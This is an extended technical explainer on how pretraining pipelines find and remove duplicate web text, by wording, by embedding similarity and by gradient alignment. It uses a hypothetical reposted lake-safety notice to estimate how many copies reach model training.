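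They therefore stopped removing documents of more than 6,000 characters, about 1,000 words of English, based on SimHash alone. Instead, they used a suffix array to look for long identical passages in those documents. They found that 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.7% of documents, because a repeated paragraph adds to the duplicated bytes without making its document a near-duplicate. Still, it suggests that much of the repetition in ordinary web text comes from passages shared by otherwise different documents.

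### The cost of remembering every document

MinHash uses little electricity compared with training. Lee and colleagues report that finding near-duplicates in C4 took 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of their estimate for training one of their larger models on it. Storage is more difficult, because a program that checks new documents against old ones has to keep an index of every band of every document it has processed.

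Khan and colleagues' system, LSHBloom, replaces that index with one Bloom filter per band. It combines the hashes in a band into a single number and checks whether that band's filter already contains it. If any filter does, the document counts as a duplicate. On 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom took three hours and 11 gigabytes of disk space, while ordinary MinHash took over 37 hours and more than 200 gigabytes. In the test with known copies, the two methods gave almost identical results. But a Bloom filter can't identify which earlier document caused the match, so the program keeps the first version it processes and doesn't build clusters.

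A Bloom filter also has to be the right size from the start, because its error rate climbs when it holds more items than planned. This is a problem for developers who add a new snapshot every month. Yang and colleagues designed PUFFER for collections that keep growing. It combines each band into an eight-byte key and stores the keys on disk in sorted lists, which it can search quickly and merge from time to time. With 16 bands, this takes 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6,500 for the standard index they tested, which also had to stay in memory. PUFFER indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the keys, and Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion.

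*FOLD* addresses the same problem with a graph that links similar signatures. Its code wasn't public, so Yang and colleagues tested a stand-in they built with the same kind of graph. The stand-in exceeded their memory limit of 900 gibibytes at about 449 million documents.

An index that keeps growing makes it harder for late copies to get through. If the Lake Tessary notice enters the collection in January, a near-identical page that the crawler first finds in June will match it. If a developer later withdraws a batch of data, for instance because of a legal complaint, PUFFER can delete the batch from its index, but it doesn't restore documents it rejected earlier for matching something in that batch. The collection may therefore lose a text entirely if the only surviving copy was in the withdrawn batch.

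### The notice on 1,000 pages

The edited notice was an easy case because no other text surrounded it. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 websites posts the notice unchanged, and that text extraction leaves 100 words of the site's own text around it. Each page then has 300 words and 296 shingles. Any two pages share the notice's 196 shingles and have 396 distinct shingles between them, so *s* is about 0.49. At FineWeb's setting, a given pair has a 4.9% chance of matching.

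Only about 41% of the pages match any other page, even though each has 999 possible partners, because the matches are concentrated on the same pages. Two pages match in a band only if all eight minimum hashes on both pages come from the notice. The notice's minimum hashes are the same on every page, so all the pages that meet this condition in a given band match each other. A page whose site text supplies even one of the eight matches no other page in that band.

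The chance that a minimum hash comes from the notice is 196/296, or 66%. All eight in a band come from it 3.7% of the time, and this happens in at least one of the 14 bands with probability

1 − (1 − (196/296)^8)^14 ≈ 0.41.

About 410 pages therefore match at least one other, and overlaps between bands join nearly all of them into a single cluster. The pipeline keeps one page from that cluster, along with the 590 or so pages that have no match. These figures are averages over possible sets of hash functions. Every page goes through the same set, so a different set could easily link 30% or 50% of the pages.

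The outcome depends heavily on how well the pipeline extracts the main text. If it leaves only 20 words of site text on each page, *s* rises to 0.83 and nearly all 1,000 pages join the cluster. Lee and colleagues' stated rule would keep all the pages with 100 words of site text as separate documents, because no pair has a similarity above 0.8.

Lee and colleagues call MinHash a good complement to their search for repeated passages. If run across the whole collection, that search would delete the notice from almost all the pages MinHash had left and keep the text around it. When both methods are used, many copies of the notice survive only if the passage search covers too small a part of the collection at a time.

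The 1,000 pages that make the same claim in their own words may share very little wording. A swimmer's blog post and a school's advice to parents can agree completely about the water and still have no run of five words in common. Even if two 200-word pages quote the same 24-word sentence from the notice, they share only 20 of 372 distinct shingles, and their chance of matching at FineWeb's setting is about one in a billion. A thousand such pages form about half a million pairs, but at those odds the pipeline would almost certainly keep every page. Yang and colleagues describe matching by wording as a complement to deduplication by meaning.

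## Same meaning, different words: when a rewording counts as a copy

MinHash compares only wording, so it would almost certainly keep all 1,000 pages that make the Lake Tessary claim in their own words. To catch them, an engineer needs to measure similarity in meaning and discard pages that are too close. A text can also count as a copy, whatever its wording, if training on it changes the model in the same way as training on an earlier text. Similarity in meaning helps determine which varied texts survive removal, but how much the remaining texts add depends on their effect on the model.

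### Placing texts by meaning

To compare meanings, a program uses a small language model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that work like coordinates. The model has learned which words occur in similar contexts, so it gives a page about bathing in a lake coordinates close to those of a page about swimming in one. Multilingual embedding models also do this for pages in different languages.

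The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Each embedding is treated as an arrow from the origin to its point, and the cosine similarity of arrows *a* and *b* is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the arrows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

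Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, built the deduplication method that later pipelines have mostly adopted. For text, it works as follows:

1. A language model with 125 million parameters reads each document, and the program saves the numbers in the model's last layer at the final token.
2. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups of nearby points. For C4, the team used 11,000 groups.
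3. Within each group, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as duplicates. From each set of duplicates, the program keeps the document farthest from the centre of the group.

The groups make the search feasible. Comparing every pair in a collection of 440 million images would take about 190 million billion comparisons, while comparing only within 50,000 groups takes about 5 trillion. But the program misses any pair split between two groups.

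Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates from redundant data. Semantic duplicates carry almost the same information in a different form, such as two sentences with the same structure and a few synonyms exchanged. Redundant data comes from separate sources but overlaps in content, like photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. By this distinction, the tourist board's notice with its adjectives replaced is a semantic duplicate of the original, while the swimmer's blog post and the school's advice to parents are closer to redundant data.

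SemDeDup's similarity threshold determines how much of each kind of duplicate it removes. In C4, strict settings mainly caught templated pages that differed in a place or a name. Looser settings also removed Nike shoe advertisements that shared no template. A small model trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept did about as well as one trained on the 96% that Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate method kept.

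In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) added a second filtering step. They first ran SemDeDup on text already deduplicated with MinHash, keeping 75% of it. They then regrouped the remaining documents and dropped those nearest the centre of each group, which are the most typical. A model with 6.7 billion parameters reached the same quality of prediction with 20% fewer training steps, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks rose by about 2%. But the models became worse at predicting ordinary web pages, because the method had removed many similar pages from the training data. The second step tends to remove typical pages that make commonplace statements, even when they have no duplicates.

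### The cost at web scale

Tirumala and colleagues used about 888 hours of graphics-processor time to embed 400 billion tokens, and saved about 4,300 hours in training the larger model. At the same rate, embedding 20.7 trillion tokens, the size of JD.com's collection, would take about 46,000 hours, or roughly two days on 1,000 processors. A large developer can afford that much computing. The actual total would probably be higher, because developers also embed text that they later discard and may prefer a larger embedding model. MinHash can run on ordinary processors, whereas NVIDIA lists graphics processors as a requirement for its ready-made version of SemDeDup.

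Searching the embeddings takes additional computation. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent finds close neighbours among images, including images of web pages, for its Hunyuan models. An index divides each set of about 10 million embeddings into 2,400 partitions, and an ordinary search checks a fixed number of them for every image. Much of that work is wasted because 75% of the web-page images had no neighbour close enough to count, compared with 30% of the images of tables. The new program stops searching after eight partitions in a row without a match. It ran 4.1 to 7.6 times faster and lost at most 1.13 percentage points of the matches that a full search would have found.

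### Why a loose threshold discards useful text

Li and colleagues tested how often a high similarity score really indicates a duplicate. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label pairs of documents from each band of similarity, then counted the pairs that their embedding model had placed close together but that GPT-4o did not consider duplicates. They compared the usual rule, under which one close match is enough to discard a document, with a voting rule of their own:

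| Cosine similarity | False matches, usual rule | False matches, voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

These rates depend on how GPT-4o classified duplicates, and its standard may be stricter than a human reader's. Still, lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.90 would remove more than five distinct documents for every additional real duplicate it caught. Li and colleagues explain that specialised technical documents are affected most, because they share so much terminology that different texts get similar embeddings.

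Under the voting rule, each close neighbour adds points against a document, from two for a similarity between 0.90 and 0.92 up to eight for a similarity of at least 0.99. The pipeline removes the document only if the total exceeds ten. It therefore keeps both pages in a near-identical pair if neither has other close neighbours, but removes a page that has many fairly close ones.

No similarity threshold can safely be reused from one embedding model to another. One model that Li and colleagues rejected gave documents high scores only because they began alike, and more than 40% of its matches in the high similarity bands were false. Hu and colleagues looked at samples and set thresholds between 0.85 and 0.93 for different kinds of images. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses 0.70 for short factual claims that train a fact-checking model, and notes that MinHash misses paraphrased claims.

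Embeddings encode a document's subject as well as its conclusion. A page warning that Lake Tessary is unsafe discusses the same lake and swimmers as the notice, in much the same vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together. A loose similarity threshold could then remove the warning along with the copies of the notice.

### Which pipelines do this

Several recent pipelines compare documents by meaning, usually after running MinHash. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes using SemDeDup to remove many similar web pages generated from templates. These pages had scored highly for quality, and MinHash could not remove them.

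Li and colleagues report that MinHash reduced their filtered collection to 7.97 billion documents and that the semantic step removed a further 19%, leaving 6.42 billion. The semantic duplicates were mainly templated pages, such as the tax calculators, and repeat captures of pages that had changed slightly too much for MinHash to match. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents. When the team left out the semantic step, the resulting model scored lower on their tests.

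*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for the manufacturing industry, reports that MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of a collection of relevant pages from FineWeb. Many of the removed pages were probably ordinary repeats, since FineWeb's builders had deduplicated each snapshot separately. SemDeDup also works on other media. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used a version of it to remove about 30% of its video training data.

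Other pipelines compare wording only. Ettinger and colleagues did so for Olmo 3, ending with 9.7 billion web documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing documents by hashes, MinHash and edit distance. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers a multilingual successor to FineWeb, describes running MinHash separately for each language, so the program never compares the Lake Tessary notice with its Finnish translation. If it did, it would find almost no shared shingles.

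Some developers deduplicate by meaning, but the practice is far from universal, and they report that it mostly catches templates and stale captures. Independent pages that happen to agree are a harder case. An embedding summarises a whole document, so a blog post about a family holiday that mentions the safe water once may lie far from the notice. Short pages only about the water would lie much closer together. If most pairs of these short pages scored above 0.90, the points under Li and colleagues' voting rule would add up quickly, and a thousand such pages would be more exposed to removal than two.

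### Duplicates by their effect on the model

Training a model on a text begins with computing a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction and relative size of the changes that would most improve the model's prediction of that text. In 2026, researchers proposed treating two texts as duplicates when their gradients point in the same direction, because training on either one then changes the model in much the same way.

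They took 1,000 texts from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and made altered versions of each, some with lightly corrupted wording and others translated. For each pair of original and altered text, they computed both gradients and the cosine similarity between them. They also repeatedly paired each original with random unrelated texts to measure how similar the gradients of unrelated texts are. They repeated this with models of different sizes and at different stages of training.

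In weaker models, two texts produced similar gradients mostly when they shared tokens. A text with a few damaged words pushed the parameters much as the original did, but a translation did not. As models became more capable, the gradients of translations aligned more closely with those of their originals, so a translation behaves more like a copy in a stronger model.

Alignment is a matter of degree, however, and the group measured it relative to unrelated pairs. A translation can score well above that baseline and still teach a model a good deal that the original did not, starting with the vocabulary of the other language. The two definitions of a copy also differ most clearly for translations. FineWeb2's pipeline keeps every language version of a notice, but a strong model may gain less from each additional version than a weak one would.

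### Crowding in large collections

The same researchers embedded all 192 million documents in a version of FineWeb-Edu from which repeated wording had already been removed. They measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. Nearest neighbours get closer as any collection grows, and up to a moderate sample size their similarity followed a smooth curve. At hundreds of billions of tokens, similarity rose sharply above that curve, and close neighbours were much more common than expected from the smaller samples.

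A simple model shows how small samples can mislead. Suppose a collection draws on *K* different meanings, all equally common. The chance that a given document shares its meaning with at least one of the other documents in a sample of *N* is about

1 − e^(−(*N* − 1)/*K*).

If *K* is a billion, that chance is 0.1% in a sample of a million documents, 9.5% in a sample of 100 million, and 63% in a sample of a billion. An engineer who inspected only the million-document sample would find almost no semantic duplicates, even though most documents in the collection have one.

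In a synthetic corpus, the sharp rise began at about a tenth of the size. Models that write training text evidently start to repeat content sooner than the web's human authors do. This matters to developers that train heavily on synthetic text, such as JD.com, and to anyone who uses one model to reword a single notice a thousand times.

### How many texts a thousand rewordings amount to

To estimate the cost of this redundancy, the group used a formula for effective sample size, the number of fully independent documents that would carry as much information as the actual collection:

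*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*).

Here *n* is the number of training documents, *K* is again the number of different meanings, and *ρ* (rho) is the alignment between the gradients of documents that share a meaning, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The same reasoning applies in opinion polling, where interviewing ten members of one family provides less information than interviewing ten strangers. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the variance of the random error by *n*. If every pair of measurements has correlation *ρ*, the variance is 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1) times what it would be for independent measurements, so the sample is equivalent to fewer independent measurements by the same factor. Dividing by *K* accounts for each document sharing its meaning with only some of the others.

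For 1,000 rewordings of one claim, *K* is 1. This stretches a formula meant for whole training collections, and nobody has measured *ρ* for a case like Lake Tessary, so the values below are only illustrations. The last column gives the length of all 1,000 gradients added together, if each has a length of 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of *ρ*:

| Alignment *ρ* | Effective number of documents | Combined push on the parameters |
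|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 707 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 1,000 |

Even slight alignment between rewordings greatly reduces the independent information they carry. At *ρ* = 0.1, a thousand rewordings carry about as much as ten unrelated documents. The first hundred are already equivalent to 9.2 documents, so the other nine hundred add less than one. Publishing more rewordings cannot raise the total above 1/*ρ*.

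By this measure, rewordings are always worth at least as much as exact copies, but the advantage of varied text shrinks as *ρ* rises. The gradient experiment suggests that *ρ* rises with a model's ability, so the thousand pages might be worth ninety documents to a weak model and ten to a strong one. Pages that differ in more than phrasing should keep more of their value. For example, the swimmer's post also describes a day at the lake, and the school's advice also includes rules for children.

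The evidence that redundancy harms larger models is less direct. The researchers trained models of up to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of limited size. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size. A formula based on pool size and the amount of computation predicted the models' error rates to within 0.8% on average. When the researchers estimated pool size from nearest-neighbour similarity instead of using the true size, the average prediction error rose only to 0.9%.

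But these repeats were exact copies, used in place of semantic duplicates because the group lacked the resources to train models with billions of parameters. The runs therefore show the effect of repetition only in models far smaller than those now in use. The claim that rewordings would have the same effect in a large model is inferred from the gradients, and it depends on how close their alignment gets to 1.

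### Redundant text can still teach its claim

Effective sample size measures how much new information the collection offers for learning language and facts in general, which is what a developer cares about. The tourist board cares about one fact, so the last column of the table is more relevant to it, and those values rise as effective sample size falls. Unrelated gradients mostly cancel when added, so 1,000 of them move the parameters only 32 times as far as one. At an alignment of 0.1, 1,000 gradients move the parameters ten times as far as unrelated ones would, because the shared part of each gradient adds to the others. Correlation between the pages therefore leaves them with very little new information but increases their combined effect on the parameters.

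In real training, the pages would have a smaller combined effect than the table's total, because the table adds up gradients computed at a single moment and a model changes as it trains. Once the model predicts the shared content well, later pages on the same theme produce smaller gradients. The same is true of exact copies, which have the largest combined gradient. But an exact copy's gradient moves the model towards the notice's exact words as much as towards their meaning. Across a thousand rewordings, the parts of the gradients specific to each phrasing tend to cancel, leaving the part they share.

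They may share the claim that the water is safe, or little more than an association between Lake Tessary and swimming, which a critic's page about bacteria would also share. Gradient alignment alone cannot distinguish the two. Finding out which one a model has learned requires experiments that train models on paraphrases and then question them about the content.

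## How many copies reach training

A pipeline may detect every copy of a text and still pass dozens of them on to the model. How many get through depends on which documents the pipeline compares with one another, what it keeps from each duplicate cluster, and how the developer weights the remaining text. Pipelines remove most copies under only some of these choices.

### The effect of scope

Yang and colleagues used their deduplication system, PUFFER, to measure how the scope of comparison affects removal. They split about 2.5 billion documents into 100 batches and processed them in order, comparing each batch with itself and all earlier batches under the same matching rule. PUFFER removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last few. The share of matches within a batch hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from matches with earlier batches.

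The documents came from a collection called dolma3_pool, which Ettinger and colleagues had apparently already deduplicated for Olmo 3. If so, a great many near-duplicates remained after that first pass. One likely reason is that Ettinger's team divided the collection into 32 shards and ran MinHash separately in each, so one copy of a text could remain in every shard. PUFFER's settings may also have been looser.

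Hardware often limits how much text can be deduplicated together. *FLUX* (2026) describes using one Bloom filter to deduplicate two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025, which reduced 602 billion tokens to 398 billion. A single filter for all 116 snapshots would not fit in memory, so a developer would have to divide the collection. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports the same problem and describes deduplicating its collection in parts, using web addresses to catch pages that recurred in different parts.

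A count of news pages shows how much the scope of deduplication matters. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for articles from state and public media. FineWeb, the English dataset, was deduplicated within each snapshot separately and contained 79 million such pages from 21 million addresses, or 3.8 copies per address. FineWeb2 was deduplicated across all snapshots, one language at a time, and contained 39 million such pages from 37 million addresses.

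### FineWeb's experiments

The difference between the two datasets comes from experiments that Penedo and colleagues published in 2024. After basic filtering, they had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 would give the best training text. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, removing every document that matched one from a newer snapshot. Some of the oldest snapshots lost at least 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall.

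To judge the result, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The model trained on the deduplicated text did only slightly better than one trained on the text before deduplication, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

The team then examined one snapshot from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. The researchers also looked at the documents and found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the kept text.

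"The FineWeb Datasets" next describes deduplicating each snapshot separately, with the same MinHash settings. This left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as before, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the RefinedWeb model. The paper then tests four simpler ways to remove the repeats that remained between snapshots. Keeping one document per address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three rules for deleting repeated lines removed between 78% and 85%. All four methods lowered the model's scores, so the released dataset has no deduplication between snapshots.

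### Why the remaining text was worse

Global deduplication kept a copy of each good page from 2013 in a newer snapshot, but it changed the proportions. Suppose each of ten snapshots contains the same 90 lasting pages, plus ten short-lived pages that appear in no other snapshot. Together they hold 900 captures of lasting pages and 100 short-lived pages, so short-lived pages make up 10% of the collection. After global deduplication, 90 lasting pages and all 100 short-lived ones remain, and the short-lived share rises to 53%. If spam tends to disappear sooner than useful pages, the collection gets worse even though no unique text is lost.

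Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters that recur in every crawl and contain hundreds of thousands of documents. Clusters with fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of crawl snapshots, may consist largely of good pages that stayed online.

A newer experiment with a larger model also found no overall gain from removing near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues ran MinHash across a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu, and only 1.01 trillion tokens remained. Each text therefore had about six near-identical copies on average, although the dataset had supposedly been deduplicated already. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller version averaged 51.5 points on eight benchmarks, slightly below the 51.9 for the original.

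These results don't mean that a model benefits from reading a page several times. *FineWeb*'s small models trained on less than 2% of the 20 trillion tokens, so they saw far fewer repeats than a model trained on everything would. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) separates the two effects more clearly by comparing random samples from DCLM, an open collection of filtered web text, with samples from a globally deduplicated version. The samples were so small compared with the collection that few documents occurred in them more than once. After one pass, the model trained on ordinary DCLM still scored higher on a group of benchmarks, with 55.0 against 53.3. A likely explanation is that a text with five copies is about five times as likely to enter a random sample, so copies give a text more weight in the selection even when the model sees it only once. After ten passes, the model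 trained on ordinary DCLM scored 49.0 and the other scored 49.5, although ordinary DCLM stayed ahead on a separate exam-style test.

Removal rates from several collections show how widely the results vary:

| Collection | What the pipeline compared | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, method chosen for release | Wording, within each snapshot | 44% of tokens |
| FineWeb, rejected method | Wording, across 96 snapshots | 89% of tokens |
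| FineWeb-Edu, cleaned again at Tencent | Wording, across the collection | 84% of tokens |
| FLUX | Wording, across two snapshots | 34% of text |
| Meituan's collection, first step | Whole-document hashes, across twelve years | 78% of documents |
| German university archive | Whole-document hashes, across 26 crawls | 86% of documents |
| Olmo 3, all steps | Hashes across 104 snapshots, then wording within shards | 75% of documents |

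These rates are not a ranking of strictness, since the collections had gone through different filters beforehand and cover different spans of time.

### Which copy stays

Some recent developers have returned to removing duplicates across whole datasets, despite FineWeb's results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicates within each source and then across the entire training mixture. This second pass would match a news article from a web crawl with the same article in a separately collected archive. The engineers accepted some false matches to work faster and catch more copies.

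Pipelines with the same scope can still keep different documents. Suppose the Lake Tessary tourist board changes one word of its 200-word notice, from "safe" to "unsafe". The two versions have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.95, so almost any MinHash pipeline will put them in one cluster. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled document in each cluster, which would be the "unsafe" version. PUFFER keeps the document it processes first, which would normally be the outdated "safe" version. FineWeb's pipeline picks at random within a snapshot. If the January and June versions are in different snapshots, it never compares them and keeps both.

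Some pipelines keep more than one document from each cluster. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a collection of computer code whose builders kept half of each near-duplicate cluster, starting with files from the most popular repositories, so a cluster of 1,000 files would leave 500. Slightly different versions of a program may each be worth keeping, which is less often true of versions of a press release.

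The copies that survive by accident are mostly worthless text. *CMASS* (2026) lists the 20 largest groups of identical documents in ClimbMix, a finished training collection. Nearly all were page templates, navigation headers or failed extractions, and the largest was an empty box from a research website. Two of the groups differed from each other only by a single space. Length mattered most, with about 20% of documents shorter than 32 tokens having an exact duplicate. The notice is much longer than these documents, at about 270 tokens.

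### Counting the notice

The simplest calculation of how many copies of the notice would survive under each of these scopes rests on three assumptions: text extraction leaves so little of each site's own text that all the pages match, each page stays unchanged while it is online, and the crawler captures every page in every snapshot.

| What the pipeline compares | 1,000 sites, one snapshot | One site, 90 snapshots | 1,000 sites, 90 snapshots |
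|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| Addresses, across all snapshots | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Wording, within each snapshot | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Hashes across all snapshots, then wording within 32 random shards | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Wording, across all snapshots | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FineWeb's method, in the third row, keeps all 90 captures of a notice that one site leaves online for 90 snapshots, but only one copy if 1,000 sites post the notice for a month. If one site already has the notice online throughout, posting it on another 999 sites adds no copies. Time online therefore matters more than the number of sites, and the premise that pipelines remove most copies is false for a single lasting page.

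The fourth row approximates Olmo 3, where the later search for repeated passages divides the data into about 57 shards and keeps at least one copy in each shard that contains the text. If the 32 copies are spread across the shards at random, about 25 shards will contain the text, so about 25 copies remain.

Ninety copies is a maximum. FineWeb's 96 snapshots run from the summer of 2013 to 2024, so a page would have to stay online for about ten years to reach it. Few pages come close. When Penedo and colleagues kept one document per address, the collection shrank to a little over a quarter of its size, so the average address had about 3.5 surviving captures. A notice posted last year could have at most about a dozen copies.

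The crawler also misses pages. If it captures a given page in one snapshot out of three, a single site yields about 30 copies over 90 snapshots. With ten such sites, 98% of the snapshots contain at least one copy, for a total of about 88. A few extra sites make up for gaps in the crawl, but hundreds more would hardly change the total.

The first assumption matters even more. If 100 words of each site's own text remain around the notice, about 590 of the 1,000 pages survive in a single snapshot. The number of sites then matters a lot, and the premise fails for mass reposting too.

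### From surviving copies to exposures

A surviving copy counts as an exposure only if the developer trains on it. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots with 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document was unique, even though the full collection held 100 copies of each. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents appeared several times, and some up to 16 times. Likewise, a random training sample of 1 trillion tokens from FineWeb's 15 trillion would contain about six of the notice's 90 copies.

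Developers seldom sample purely at random, and their sampling weights can affect the number of copies that reach training more than deduplication does. Ettinger and colleagues removed as much repetition as they could, then reintroduced it for the text they considered best. They sorted the web documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels using scores from a small classifier. For each topic, they drew a curve that set how often to repeat each level, up to seven times. In their example, the model never trains on the lowest 40% and trains seven times on the top 5%.

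The 25 surviving copies of the notice have almost the same wording, so they would probably get similar scores. Under that example curve, they could get 175 exposures in total or none. A single well-written page in the top 5% would get seven exposures without any reposting.

This approach also addresses the problem Penedo and colleagues found. Global deduplication raises the share of short-lived junk, but a quality filter can then remove it. Olmo 3 alone doesn't show which order of steps is best, because Ettinger's team changed many other things too.

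### Weighting by the number of copies

Ettinger and colleagues note that a high duplicate count is a weak sign of good quality, but they discarded their counts. Idahl and colleagues kept theirs. Other developers have used such counts to decide how often a model should train on a text, a step called rehydration.

The TxT360 dataset used weights chosen by hand. *FineWeb2* reports that TxT360 repeated a document three times if it had two to five copies, five times for up to 100 copies, eight times for up to 1,000, and ten times above that. Under this rule, the tourist board's notice on 1,000 sites would get eight exposures instead of one. The first few copies triple the exposures, but going from 100 copies to 1,000, ten times as many, raises them only from five to eight.

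Mass reposting has less effect under *FineWeb2*'s own rule. *FineWeb2* kept one document from each cluster and recorded the cluster's size, then ran its quality filters and measured the share of documents rejected at each size. In French and most other languages examined, rejection rates were above average both for texts with no copies and for the most-copied texts, and lowest for sizes in between. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of ten, every size with an above-average rate got a weight of one, and the rest got weights between the two.

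Models trained on the rehydrated text generally scored higher, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. The range of favoured cluster sizes depends on the size of the language's collection, so 1,000 copies might be ordinary in a large collection but extreme in a small one, in which case the notice would appear only once in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a similar scheme for European Portuguese. Its weights rise with cluster size but are capped for very large clusters, which its builders regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

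A publisher with a moderate number of copies could thus gain from rehydration, if the text also passes the quality filters. A cluster's size does not show why the copies exist. The count is the same for 90 captures of one page that stayed online, 90 newspapers that chose to print an agency story, and 90 sites under one owner.

### Agreement between datasets

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined public web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, ran MinHash across them, and kept a text only if near-identical versions occurred in at least two of the datasets. Repeats within one dataset don't count, so this measure is harder to inflate than a raw count of copies. They reason that each dataset's builders used their own filters, so a text that passed several sets of filters is probably good.

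To test the idea, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens of each kind of text. The scores are averages over several tasks, adjusted so that guessing gives zero:

| Language | Best single dataset | All datasets, deduplicated | Texts found in two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

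Selecting the shared texts beat using the best single dataset every time. Compared with combining and deduplicating all the datasets, it was clearly better only in Arabic, almost the same in Turkish and slightly worse in Hindi.

The datasets are also less independent than the reasoning requires. Many draw on the same Common Crawl snapshots, and CulturaX consists partly of cleaned text from mC4, the multilingual version of C4. A text in both C4 and CulturaX may therefore have been selected once and then cleaned again, rather than selected twice independently. Agreement between datasets isn't necessary for quality either. Most of ArabicWeb24 was distinctive, with about 94% of its documents surviving deduplication against the other Arabic datasets, yet it was the best single dataset in Arabic.

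Under this rule, the notice on 1,000 sites would count at most once for each dataset, or seven times in Arabic. Reposting could still help it reach the minimum of two. Suppose each of two datasets has an independent 10% chance of including any given page. A notice on one site has a 1% chance of being in both, while a notice on 50 sites has a 99% chance. But the chances are not independent if a quality filter rejects the wording, because it will reject the same wording on all 50 sites. Reposting therefore helps much more when the crawl misses pages than when a filter rejects the text.

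A text that qualifies for the selected collection gains modestly. It still has only one copy, but in Arabic the selected collection is less than a third the size of the full deduplicated one, so that copy makes up about 3.3 times as large a share.

### A copy budget for each passage

Wang and colleagues use a formula to set how many copies of each repeated line or sentence to keep. Random shards preserve rare repeats more than common ones. The researchers considered this useful but did not want it to depend on how engineers divided the data, so they built the pattern into the formula.

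For a piece that occurs *C* times and is *L* characters long, the budget is

1 + (*C* × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1) − 1) × *α*,

rounded up to a whole number. The expression with *C* and *N* is the earlier estimate of how many copies survive in *N* shards, but *N* is now just a setting, which they fixed at 33.3. The factor *α* is 1 − *L*/512 and cannot fall below zero. Any piece of 512 characters or more therefore keeps one copy, however often it occurs.

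The program divides the notice into sentences of perhaps 100 characters each. For a sentence of that length, the formula gives these budgets:

| Occurrences in the collection | Copies kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 33 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

Past about 33 occurrences, wider reposting reduces the number of copies that survive. A sentence on 1,000 pages ends up with fewer copies than it would if it were on only two. The number of surviving copies can be somewhat higher than the budget because the program keeps marked stretches shorter than 100 characters to avoid breaking documents into fragments.

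Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that kept a single copy of every repeated piece, after the same document-level MinHash step. The model trained with copy budgets averaged 52.9 points, and the one trained with single copies averaged 52.1. Ordinary suffix-array deduplication in shards reached 52.8, so most of the benefit came from keeping some repeats and very little from the exact formula. These results give developers a reason to keep a few copies of moderately common sentences, but not hundreds.

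### What the leading laboratories do not disclose

Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their methods of preparing training data as "closely guarded trade secrets". They noted that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, were released without their training data. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes several deduplication rules, but without the data nobody outside the company can count the copies that got through.

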